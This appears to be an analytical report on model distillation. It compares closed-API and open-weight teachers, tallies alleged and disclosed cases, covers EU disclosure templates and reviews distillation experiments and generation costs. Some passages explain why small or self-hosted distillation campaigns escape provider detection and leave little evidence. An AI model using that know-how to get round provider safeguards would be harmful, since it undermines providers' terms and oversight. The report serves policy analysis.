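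No report has Meta saying where the teachers ran. The company expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, so it could easily have run all three models itself. It would also have had little reason to send prompts about an unreleased model to a competitor's servers. Self-hosting is therefore more likely than for Inkling, but the evidence that Meta used these teachers at all is weaker because it comes from unnamed people.

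### Cases at the edge of the definition

The US security agencies' claim that Moonshot used GPT-oss-20b is a third case, for which they gave no share of training.

There is better evidence of where the teacher ran for a synthetic dataset from Pleias, a French AI company. Hugging Face's *SYNTH* reports that the whole project, including data generation and experiments, took 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. The final training runs took less than 1,000 of those hours. Pleias got the computing time through Genci, the French agency that allocates hours on public supercomputers such as Jean Zay. If generation used those processors, the teacher must have been an open-weight model or one that Pleias controlled. The total does not separate generation from experiments, so it does not show how much computing time the data alone took.

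Developers also build on open-weight models without distilling them. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* notes that Cursor, which makes programming software, based its coding model on Kimi K2.5. A developer who continues training another company's weights inherits the model's abilities directly and need not generate any examples with it. API companies would not see this either, but it does not belong in a count of distillation cases.

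### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers public datasets, data from third parties, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources. For synthetic data, a provider must state whether it, or someone acting for it, created AI-generated data to train the model. If so, it must name the general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and give information about any other models used, including its own unreleased ones.

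In its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ticked "yes" for synthetic data and marked text and images. In the space for the teachers' names, it wrote that it had used "internal models and third party models" for tasks that included augmentation, evaluation and generating examples. The summary does not name Kimi K2.5, but the launch announcement, which has the same date, does.

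The other formal documents are no more specific. Inkling's model card describes some sources of the training data as "synthetically generated or augmented". Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, which covers its models in general, confirms that the company generates and uses synthetic data. NVIDIA's own page for Inkling lists "synthetic" among the methods of data collection and gives the size of the datasets as undisclosed. Outsiders can tell whether Inkling's teachers were open or closed only because of one sentence in a product announcement.

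A provider could also fully answer every question on the template and still leave the extent of self-hosting unclear. The template has no field for how much data each teacher produced or who ran the teacher. A provider reports the total size of its text data in one of three bands, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Inkling would stay in that band whether its training data included a billion synthetic tokens or a trillion.

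Some synthetic data could fall outside the synthetic-data section, which covers data that the provider created or had others create. A developer who downloads someone else's published synthetic dataset would presumably report it under public datasets. Thinking Machines named only Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, in that section and described the rest in general terms. A company that saved its chatbot's conversations with customers might report them as user data, even if a closed model had secretly written the replies, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot and DeepSeek.

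### Counting the known cases

A count of known cases depends heavily on what counts as one case. The table below covers sources published between December 2025 and November 2026 and follows these rules:

- A developer counts once for each type of teacher, however many campaigns, models or sources are involved.
- A source must identify the developer and at least one outside teacher. This excludes the unnamed actors in Google's report and Pleias's dataset.
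- Distillation from a developer's own models does not count, and neither does further training of another company's weights.
- Each case goes in the row for the kind of source that first reported it during the period.
- Allegations count in the same way as admissions, so a place in the table does not mean that anyone has proved the case.

| How the case became known | Closed API teacher | Open-weight teacher |
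|---|---|---|
| Accusation by an API company or US agency | 7: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Xiaomi, Z.AI | 1: Moonshot (GPT-oss-20b) |
| Unnamed sources in the press | 0 | 1: Meta (Gemma, gpt-oss, Qwen) |
| Developer's own account | 0 | 1: Thinking Machines (Kimi K2.5 and others) |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

By this count, 70% of the known cases used closed APIs. The developers in the three open-weight cases did not say whether they ran the teacher themselves or bought its outputs from a host, so no case is confirmed as self-hosted.

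All seven closed-API cases behind the 70% are in the first row, where they make up 88% of the eight cases. The other two rows have two cases between them, and neither used a closed API. Any case that a closed-API company detects in its own logs necessarily involves a closed API.

Counting model families instead of cases gives a different closed share, 50%. The agencies' advisory names four closed families as teachers (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok), and the open-weight cases involve four more (Kimi, Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen). The share of training data would be more useful than either count, but the open-weight cases have no published dataset sizes. For example, the closed share cannot be calculated from Anthropic's 151 million exchanges with Alibaba because the quantity of Kimi K2.5 output is unknown.

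The table also omits much of the open-weight use that developers have made public. Websites that host datasets, such as Hugging Face, let publishers name the model that generated each one, so these descriptions would be the natural place to count teachers. Each developer who named an open-weight teacher there would add a case to the right-hand column, and four more cases would bring the closed share down to half. This count would have its own bias, though, because it would omit developers who keep their data private.

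### How detection distorts the share

The size of the distortion depends on how likely each kind of project is to become known. Suppose there are C projects with closed teachers and W projects with open-weight teachers. If outsiders learn of a fraction p of the closed projects and a fraction q of the open-weight ones, the closed share among known cases is, on average,

C × p / (C × p + W × q).

In a hypothetical set of 100 distillation projects, 10 use closed APIs and 90 use open-weight teachers, so the true closed share is 10%. If outsiders learn of half of the closed-API projects and none of the open-weight ones, all five known cases used closed APIs, and the observed closed share is 100%. If they also learn of 5% of the open-weight projects, the expected count is five closed and 4.5 open-weight, and the observed closed share is about 53%.

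| Closed projects that become known | Open-weight projects that become known | Expected known cases, closed and open-weight | Observed closed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5 and 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 5 and 4.5 | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 5 and 45 | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 2 and 36 | 5% |

The share of known cases that used closed APIs matches the true share only when closed-API and open-weight projects are equally likely to become known. Better detection of closed-API projects alone can make the estimate less accurate. If API companies went from catching 50% of these projects to catching all of them, while outsiders still learned of 5% of the open-weight ones, the observed share would rise from 53% to 69%, further from the true 10%.

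The odds of closed to open-weight projects among known cases equal the true odds multiplied by p/q, so dividing the observed odds by p/q gives an estimate of the true odds. In the table of known cases, the observed odds are seven to three. If closed projects were just as likely to become known as open-weight ones, the true closed share would be 70%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 44%, and if they were ten times as likely, about 19%.

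Nobody has published good estimates of either rate. For self-hosted teachers, q depends only on disclosure, leaks and investigations. If those sources revealed no cases, the calculation would be impossible, because an observed closed-API share of 100% would be consistent with any number of hidden open-weight projects.

The cases in the first row are also not independent. The accusers may have drawn on one another's evidence, and once investigators suspect a developer, they are more likely to find its other campaigns. Counting each developer once reduces the second problem but cannot remove it, because a lead from one provider can still help another identify a developer it would have missed.

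### What developers choose to disclose

Developers' own accounts are biased the other way, toward open-weight teachers. A company that trains on a closed model's outputs in breach of the provider's terms has good reasons not to disclose it, since it could lose its accounts, face legal action or be named in a government advisory. A company that uses a permissively licensed model risks none of these. Thinking Machines could name Kimi K2.5 in a launch announcement with little risk, whereas a comparable statement about unauthorised use of Claude would be an admission that it had broken the provider's terms.

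In the last row of the second table above, API companies catch 20% of the closed projects, while developers disclose none of the closed projects and 40% of the open-weight projects. The observed closed share is 5%, half the true share. Someone who relied only on training reports could therefore conclude that developers had largely stopped using closed teachers, even if many still used them.

Developers do not always follow these incentives. Stanford researchers openly described using an OpenAI model to generate the training data for Alpaca. Developers can also have reasons not to name a teacher even when its licence allows its use. According to The Decoder, Meta's reported use of Qwen clashed with Mark Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship. A developer may also not want competitors to copy its choice of teachers. Thinking Machines disclosed Kimi K2.5 in one document but left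 it out of another that had a space for it.

A training report that names only open-weight teachers is good evidence that the developer used them, but weak evidence that it used no others. For example, the statement about the bootstrap in Inkling's announcement covers only one stage of training. Inkling's EU summary covers all of training, but its vague phrase "third party models" could include closed ones, used with or without their owners' permission. No public evidence shows that it does.

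Combining developers' accounts with provider reports does not make their biases cancel out. The observed share of cases that used closed APIs depends on how many cases each source contributes, and so on how hard API companies look for distillation and how much developers choose to publish. Even if no developer switched teachers, the share would rise if American companies campaigned to expose more distillation, and fall if detailed dataset descriptions became more common.

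### Second-hand distillation

In second-hand distillation, the indirect copying that CNAS describes, a student learns from an open-weight teacher that itself learned from a closed model. The accusations that Moonshot distilled GPT and Claude models raise this possibility for Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 inherited abilities from those models, Thinking Machines could have passed some of them to Inkling without sending a request to OpenAI or Anthropic. Both steps are uncertain. Even if the accusations are accurate, they do not show which of Kimi K2.5's abilities came from the closed models.

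Suppose a developer sends 3 million requests to a closed model, trains on the responses and releases the resulting weights. Ten other developers then each generate a million examples on their own copies. The closed provider's logs contain only the 3 million requests from one customer, although 11 developers now hold data with some connection to its model. Blocking the first developer after those requests would not have affected the other ten.

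The website gmagazine, a minor source, reports that Thinking Machines trained an early version of Inkling-Small, a lighter model, partly by on-policy distillation from Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) confirms only the use of synthetic or augmented data. If the report is right, a closed model's influence could have passed through Kimi K2.5 and Inkling to Inkling-Small. In its July announcement, Thinking Machines recommended Inkling-Small for "generating synthetic data for other models", and that use would add another step.

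The teacher's influence probably weakens during later training. After its bootstrap, Inkling went through more than 30 million rollouts of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct and economical answers regardless of their origin. Thinking Machines observed that Inkling's reasoning became more compressed during this training. On one physics problem, an early version began with "We need to understand" and a later version began with "We need determine". Outsiders have less text to compare when a student has moved this far from its teacher's phrasing, even if it has kept abilities it first acquired from the teacher.

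Whether Inkling counts as a closed-API case therefore depends on the purpose of the count. The table classifies developers by the model they queried directly, which is the right basis for judging what an API company could have detected. Tracing the origin of Inkling's abilities would also require looking at Kimi K2.5's own training. But counting every model with a closed ancestor as a closed-API case would make the category very broad and would include student models whose developers never had an account with a closed provider.

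Second-hand distillation can also be lawful at every step. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed but release the open-weight gpt-oss and Gemma. Leading laboratories regularly distil their own models, so gpt-oss and Gemma could have abilities that their owners first developed in closed models. If Meta trained Avocado on outputs from these open-weight models, Avocado may have learned indirectly from the closed ones.

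## Experiments and benchmarks on open-weight models as teachers

Thinking Machines, a well-funded company, found the open-weight Kimi K2.5 good enough to use as a teacher for one stage of training, but this does not show whether a closed teacher would have produced a better student. Researchers can test that by training the same student on the same questions with different teachers. The clearest experiments of this kind date from 2025. They used models that newer ones have overtaken, and they mostly covered mathematics, science and programming problems whose answers are easy to check.

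### One set of questions, two teachers

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how little data it takes to make a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and sent each to a Gemini model through Google's API, which at the time returned the reasoning trace as well as the answer. They then dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve and picked 1,000 of the rest, across about 50 subjects, to form a dataset called s1K. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

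A week after releasing this model, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to generate new traces for the same 1,000 questions, then repeated the training. The two resulting students differed only in their teacher model.

| Test | Number of questions | Student taught by Gemini | Student taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Extra questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 92.6% | 94.4% | 9 |
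| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 198 | 56.6% | 60.6% | 8 |
| AIME 2024 (US high-school contest) | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 7 |

The student with the open-weight teacher did better on every test. Two extra questions out of 30 could be luck, but seven are less likely to be, and the 2025 contest came out after the researchers had released the first model. Their selection rules also gave Gemini a small advantage, because they admitted some questions only if Gemini had answered them correctly.

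R1 was the stronger teacher in math, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against Gemini's 60.0%, and that difference is enough to explain the result. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and got a worse student than with R1, but they did not publish the scores. The experiment shows that in early 2025 an open-weight model could match or beat the closed models available as teachers, but it is poor evidence about closed models released since.

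An automated grader judged 53.6% of Gemini's solutions and 63.0% of R1's to be correct. The researchers also kept the traces marked incorrect, because they cared more about teaching the student how to reason than teaching it specific answers.

The student taught by R1 with 1,000 examples also did about as well as a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples. The student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, against 49.6% for DeepSeek's model, and the two were a tenth of a point apart on MATH500. The comparison on AIME 2024 is unclear because the paper gives two different scores for DeepSeek's model, 72.6% and 58.3%.

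A project this small could escape detection even with a closed teacher. The 59,029 requests for the whole pool are about 40% of the number in the smallest campaign that Anthropic attributed to a named company in February 2026. A developer who already knew which 1,000 questions to ask could have sent only those.

### The best problem-solver is not always the best teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. They changed one step at a time, such as the source of the questions or the number of answers drawn for each. In each experiment they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, except in experiments that tested the choice of teacher.

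When the researchers compared teachers, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, produced better students than R1 even though it scored lower than R1 on the same tests. This fits Lambert's remark that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The researchers then used QwQ-32B to write 1.2 million examples. The student trained on them averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The teacher explains only part of that gap, since the two projects also used different questions, starting models and amounts of data.

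With R1 as the teacher throughout, the choice of questions made a large difference. A student trained on the best source of programming questions averaged 27.5% on the code tests, while one trained on the worst source in the paper's summary averaged 7.0%. For mathematics, the scores ranged from 38.6% to 58.8%. A developer with an open-weight teacher and good questions could easily do better than one with a stronger closed teacher and poor questions.

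The project still used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, where the researchers needed a language model to write new questions in these experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise used Claude to sort questions by subject and to grade answers, including R1's. The company serving Claude would therefore have received R1's solutions to the 1,000 questions, but not the requests that produced them.

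Guha and colleagues drew far more answers from their teachers. If each of the 1,000 experiments needed fresh responses, the teachers generated about 31.6 million, roughly twice the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic's first disclosure attributed to three companies. The real number is probably lower because some experiments could reuse answers, but this academic project may still have drawn as many responses from open-weight teachers as the three companies allegedly drew from Claude. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have served the project's requests.

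Two other papers suggest why a weaker model might teach well. *Style over Substance* (2025) compared a dataset of traces from a leading reasoning model with one from a standard model without special reasoning training. The researchers had edited the second set to copy the structure and vocabulary of reasoning traces. Students trained on the two sets performed comparably. If that holds widely, much of what a student gains from traces is working habits, such as checking a step before going on, which a modest model can supply.

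The second paper, *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), describes a 7-billion-parameter teacher rewarded for outputs that help a student learn instead of for solving problems. Its raw outputs produced better students than carefully edited traces from teachers orders of magnitude larger. This training requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can do it with a downloaded model but not with one available only through an API.

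Larger models within the same family are also not reliably better teachers. Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters preferred wrong solutions 36.3%, 35.5% and 34.7% of the time on one set of mathematics problems. But on a set of difficult knowledge questions, the rate rose with size, from 59.7% to 65.6%.

### OpenAI's test of exact reasoning traces

In an internal study it described in November 2026, OpenAI tried to measure how much a student model gains from exact reasoning traces compared with summaries.

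OpenAI reports that it trained two copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One copy received what a user normally sees, with a summary in place of the full reasoning, while the other received the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI trained both with supervised fine-tuning and then a light round of reinforcement learning, and measured how much cybersecurity skill each gained.

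After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. Press accounts agree on that but differ on what remained after reinforcement learning:

- O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the exact-trace student stayed ahead after both stages and mentions no conditions.
- Asianet Newsable reports that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, meaning when the student could use more computation to work on each problem.
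- OKDIARIO reports that the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the highest amount of computation tested and that the other student won at lower amounts.

The second and third accounts are compatible, and O'Shei's sentence looks like a shortened version of the same finding. The best-supported reading is that the advantage survived reinforcement learning only when the student had a large thinking budget. Only OKDIARIO reports that the summary-taught student did better at lower budgets.

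Length may explain such a reversal. A student trained on full traces tends to write long ones. If it needs 20,000 tokens to finish a problem and the limit is 10,000, it is cut off before reaching an answer, while a student trained on summaries may finish in 6,000. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the exact-trace student regained its lead when the limit rose.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that hidden reasoning deserves protection, and it presents the study as support for hiding reasoning. The mixed result is more credible because OpenAI reported it despite that interest. But the press accounts give no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

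The experiment also leaves out the comparison that matters most for self-hosting, because both of OpenAI's students had the same teacher. In practice, a developer chooses between a stronger closed teacher that returns summaries and a weaker open-weight teacher that returns full traces. The closed teacher's extra ability could easily outweigh its missing traces if exact traces add little after reinforcement learning, but the weaker teacher could be the better choice if they add a lot. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results, which makes it hard to tell where the value of a leading model's traces comes from.

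### Correcting a student on its own work

Text from a teacher shows the student how the teacher behaves in situations the teacher gets into. The student makes different mistakes, so once it has written a wrong intermediate step, it may be in a situation its training examples never covered.

On-policy distillation reduces this problem by training on the student's own text. At each position, the teacher gives the probability that it would have assigned to every possible next token. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from Thinking Machines Lab, uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. With q for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's, the loss is

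L = E over y ~ q of Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₍<t₎) ln [ q(v | x, y₍<t₎) / p(v | x, y₍<t₎) ].

Here x is the prompt, y is a response the student wrote, t runs over the positions in that response, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The term y₍<t₎ is the response text before position t. At each position, the inner sum is zero if the student and teacher agree and grows as they diverge.

In the earlier problem, a train leaves at 22:50 and travels for 3 hours 25 minutes. Suppose the student has correctly written that three hours later it is 1:50 and is about to add the remaining 25 minutes. For simplicity, this example treats each time as one token.

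| Next token | Student's probability q | Teacher's probability p | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:15 | 0.55 | 0.97 | −0.31 |
| 2:05 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.48 |
| 2:25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 |

Nearly all the loss comes from "2:05", an error to which the student assigns a much higher probability than the teacher does. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss at this position falls to about 0.06. At the earlier positions, where the two models already agreed, the loss is close to zero and training changes little.

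The ordinary (forward) divergence weights each term by the teacher's probability instead, and gives only about 0.50 for the same numbers. It penalises the student mainly for giving too little probability to outputs that have high probability under the teacher. Zhan and colleagues explain that a small student trained this way tends to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, including regions where the student's own text makes no sense. The reverse form lets a small student concentrate on the teacher's most probable outputs.

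A developer cannot get the same result with less computation by using a stored file of the teacher's text. In principle, they could estimate the reverse divergence from that text by reweighting each example according to how likely the student was to generate it. When Zhan and colleagues tried this with a pair of Gemma models, their estimates ranged from slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true divergence, to almost 100 billion. The student therefore has to generate new text throughout training, and the teacher has to score it.

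The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* gives evidence that off-policy training can do harm. In its experiment, a student trained on an even mixture of two kinds of data, with a label in the prompt for each. Afterwards, the student's performance had dropped under one label but not the other. The post concludes that the student had learned habits specific to one context, which hurt it there without erasing its general ability. Lu describes on-policy distillation as a way to recover behaviour that a model has lost while training on new material.

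On-policy distillation also has limits. A teacher that prefers wrong attempts will push the student towards them, and teachers often did this in Zhan and colleagues' tests. The calculation is also simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, which is normal within one model family but uncommon between companies. A developer using another company's model as the teacher may have to convert between vocabularies or choose a student from the teacher's family.

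A customer of a closed model can approximate the method by asking it to grade the student's attempts. The customer gets one judgement or a few comments per attempt, whereas access to the weights gives a full set of probabilities at every token. This approach also produces repetitive grading requests like those Anthropic noticed in DeepSeek's case.

On-policy distillation on a developer's own machines leaves less evidence than the methods in the provider reports. The teacher writes no text, so there may be no file of teacher outputs for an inspector to find. Any training text the developer keeps comes from the student. To detect the distillation, an inspector would have to read the training code or notice that a second model was loaded alongside the one in training.

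### Students that pass their teachers

Inkling scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on benchmarks. This suggests that an open-weight teacher limits what a developer can build with it less strictly than it would if a student could only copy its teacher. Two mechanisms could explain this.

The first is selection. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If a developer draws 16 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or about 99.7%. A program that checks the answers can discard the wrong attempts, so the student sees correct solutions to nearly every problem of this difficulty, as if it were learning from a better teacher.

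Experiments give only mixed support for the idea that drawing many answers per question and filtering out the bad ones improves students. Guha and colleagues found that drawing many answers helped substantially, because it made the dataset at least 16 times larger, but none of the many filtering methods they tried gave a significant gain. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a strong student on traces of which more than a third were wrong. Filtering may matter less when the student is mainly learning how to reason than when it has to learn facts or reliable procedures.

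Reinforcement learning is the second mechanism and probably the more important one. The training program rewards the student for correct answers, whether or not the teacher could have found them. A student that solves a problem once in 50 tries can learn to solve it most of the time, so the teacher's role is to get the student to that first success.

Both mechanisms need a way to check the result. They work well for contest mathematics and for code that comes with tests. For a legal memo or the design of a large program, a developer has to rely on a model's judgement, and the quality of that judgement limits how well the mechanisms work.

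### How far behind open-weight teachers are

When researchers compared teachers in early 2025, open-weight and closed models performed similarly in the subjects tested. In the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled, DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on AIME 2024 (mathematics) and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond (science). OpenAI's o1 got 74.4% and 77.3%, and its o3-mini at the highest setting got 83.8% and 79.7%. A developer who chose R1 as a teacher gave up little teacher accuracy in mathematics and somewhat more in science.

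The gap between open-weight and frontier models has to be measured again for every generation, and it can differ between subjects. In an August 2026 Fortune article, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Chinese open-weight models had been getting "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. This is a journalist's description, with no figure for the distance.

How much a capability gap between teachers matters to a developer depends on the length of the task. If an open-weight teacher solves a type of problem in 20% of attempts and a closed one in 60%, the developer needs an average of five attempts for each correct example from the open-weight teacher and about 1.7 from the closed one. The open-weight teacher therefore needs three times as much generation, which takes only more hardware and electricity.

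A less reliable teacher is at a greater disadvantage on long tasks because errors accumulate. Suppose the open-weight teacher gets each step right 95% of the time and the closed one 99%, and that a single error ruins the job. Over 20 steps, the teachers succeed in about 36% and 82% of attempts. Over 100 steps, they succeed in about 0.6% and 37%, so the open-weight teacher needs about 60 times as many attempts for each success. Real agents can notice and repair errors, which shrinks the difference, but it should still grow with the length of the task. A small lead in reliability that matters little for a dataset of mathematics problems can therefore matter a great deal for a dataset of long programming sessions.

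This matches the focus on coding and agents in the campaigns Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot. It also means that the 2025 experiments, which used short questions, tested open-weight teachers on the kind of task they do best.

### Why makers of open-weight models still queried closed ones

Several of the accused companies make leading open-weight models themselves, such as Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's R1 and its successors, and Alibaba's Qwen. They could have used these as teachers without fake accounts, resold access or the risk of appearing in a government advisory. If the accusations are right, they went to considerable trouble to query closed models instead, which suggests they thought closed models were better teachers.

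The choice shows that the companies thought closed models were worth the cost and risk for some purpose. They could have had several reasons for paying for these models, so closed models are not necessarily better teachers in general.

The obvious candidate explanation for distilling Claude instead of a self-hosted open-weight model is that Claude is a better teacher. That fits the focus on long agent tasks and MiniMax's reported rush to use a newly launched Claude model, since a company that wanted only ordinary data would have had no reason to hurry.

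A shortage of computing power is another possible reason for a company to query a closed model, even for data that its own model could have written equally well. CNAS lists distillation alongside smuggled chips, rented foreign hardware and industrial espionage as ways for Chinese developers to make up for their shortage of chips. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the quality of a distilled student depends partly on how many outputs the developer can get and partly on how much compute it has for training. Querying a closed API leaves the developer's own chips free for that training. If this explanation is right, export controls encourage API distillation, and a developer with plenty of chips has much less reason to do it.

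Some companies may have wanted a grader, as DeepSeek allegedly did. A company that uses its own model to grade its next model risks passing on the first model's blind spots, and an outside grader reduces that risk. Grading needs few requests compared with bulk generation, which is consistent with the small size of DeepSeek's campaign.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed live customer conversations to Claude, and may have done so simply to give their customers better answers. If that was the main reason, outsiders can infer little about teacher models from the choice of Claude.

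If the US agencies are right, Moonshot used GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, as a teacher, even though its own model has about a trillion parameters and the agencies also accuse it of extracting data from several of the strongest closed models. Perhaps GPT-oss-20b was cheap to run, or wrote in a style that suited the student. American companies' choices are also hard to interpret. Thinking Machines and, reportedly, Meta used open-weight teachers, but they may have done so for legal reasons, since they had more to lose from breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

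Provider reports also leave out any data the same companies generated with their own models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that closed models had some value to these companies in addition to their own, but we can infer little from it about how much of the data came from each.

Some findings suggest that distillation from closed models matters less than the companies' accusations imply. One student trained on a thousand well-chosen examples performed about as well as another trained on 800,000. Changing the questions affected scores more than most people would expect, and reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher. But these experiments used small students and short problems. For a company trying to match the best models at long programming tasks, a few successful examples that its own teacher almost never produces could help more than millions that the teacher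 produces easily.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distill closed models, even if they substantially raise the cost of distillation or reduce the quality of the student models. That judgement concerns what developers will attempt, and leaves open how much of their work would move to open-weight teachers if closed ones became expensive enough.

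### The future supply of open-weight teachers

Self-hosted distillation depends on companies continuing to publish strong weights. In August 2026, Meta announced that it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan describes as the company's most advanced model on the market. On the same day, it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Meta had trained Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, a larger model it had kept private, so a student model that uses Glimmer as a teacher learns indirectly from Muse Spark. Releasing the Muse Spark 1.2 weights would let developers use the larger model as a teacher directly, subject to Meta's licence terms.

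Meta's plan would also make developers less dependent on Chinese models. Zuckerberg wrote in the accompanying essay that he did not think restricting access to foreign open-source models was effective, and that American ones should be the best in the world. If he succeeds, American companies that now use Kimi or Qwen as teachers would have a domestic alternative of similar strength.

The supply of new open-weight models could also shrink. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best weights, or their government could limit foreign access to them. American companies could decide to sell access instead because it pays better, as Meta reportedly considered doing with Avocado. None of this would affect weights that developers have already downloaded. They can keep running and copying those files, whereas a closed provider can end a customer's access by banning the account or retiring the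 model.

An aging open-weight teacher loses value slowly. It can still write reasoning traces, grade simple answers and generate questions, and a student trained with reinforcement learning may far surpass it. But it falls further behind the newest closed models with each release, and even a small gap can make successful examples of long tasks rare. A freeze on new open-weight releases would therefore hurt developers most in the areas where the accused companies allegedly turned to Claude.

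Owners might also publish weights that people can run but not easily distil. Zhan and colleagues retrained teachers with a combined reward for doing well on the task, staying close to the original model, and diverging from a stand-in for the student. The teachers kept their own performance, but the performance of students that learned from them collapsed. When the researchers reversed the sign of the last term, the teachers produced better students than standard methods did. Developers with the weights might be able to train the resistance away, and they would still have the older, unprotected models.

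## Measurements of the hardware and cost of generating data on one's own machines

An open-weight teacher is usually free to download, but a developer who hosts it has to supply the chips. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how much text the developer needs, how fast the teacher generates it and what the machines cost. Published figures for all three can be used to estimate how long a developer would need to generate as much text on its own hardware as the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026.

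### How much text developers generate

The largest published projects rewrite web pages into cleaner text for pretraining. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of doing this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), then released FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. They cite Nemotron-CC, an earlier Nvidia project that rephrased two trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code.

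Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges it detected. At 10,000 tokens per response, the 16 million exchanges would total 160 billion output tokens, about a third of FinePhrase and a fiftieth of the Trinity data. A typical response may have been much shorter. In Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), Inkling generated 1,100 to 1,900 tokens on each of five exam-style questions at medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort it generated 1,700 to 3,700, except on one question where it ran past its 6,000-token limit. So 2,000 tokens is a reasonable guess for an answer that includes its full reasoning, and 10,000 is a guess for hard problems.

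Reinforcement learning needs similar amounts of text. Inkling's 30 million rollouts would total 90 billion tokens at 3,000 tokens each, and several times more if many were long coding sessions. The student generates its own rollouts, so a company that trains a model this way already has the machines and software for bulk generation and could use them to run a downloaded teacher with little extra work.

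The chip time a dataset takes depends heavily on the size of the model that writes it. Niklaus and colleagues compared three projects by hours on Nvidia's H100, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models):

| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | H100 GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | more than 10,000 | less than 2.5 million |
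| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | about 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | about 33.1 million |

FinePhrase used a very small model because, in its experiments, generators with more than about a billion parameters seldom made better pretraining data. That result applies to rephrasing existing text. A small model cannot write correct solutions to hard programming tasks, so distilling reasoning or agent skills needs larger teachers, which generate data at speeds closer to REWIRE's or lower.

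A model first reads its input, which it can process in parallel, and then writes its output one token at a time, which is slower. Output tokens are therefore priced higher than input tokens. *SLS-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 at $14 per million output tokens and $1.75 per million input tokens. A server can also store its work on text it has already read and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. GPT-5.2's price for these cached tokens is $0.18 per million.

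Checking the data can use far more tokens than writing it. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a small Llama model generated one dataset for $15.56, reading 273 million tokens and writing 24 million. A larger Qwen model then judged the 105,882 answer pairs left after filtering, reading 958 million tokens and writing 1.3 billion. The judging cost $1,053, almost 99% of the total. The cost gap was much smaller in *SLS-Bench*, where verification cost about twice as much as generation.

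### How fast large open-weight models run

In 2025, DeepSeek published figures for the system that served its V3 and R1 models. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that in 24 hours the system processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. That output exceeds the 160 billion tokens that the 16 million exchanges would contain at 10,000 tokens each.

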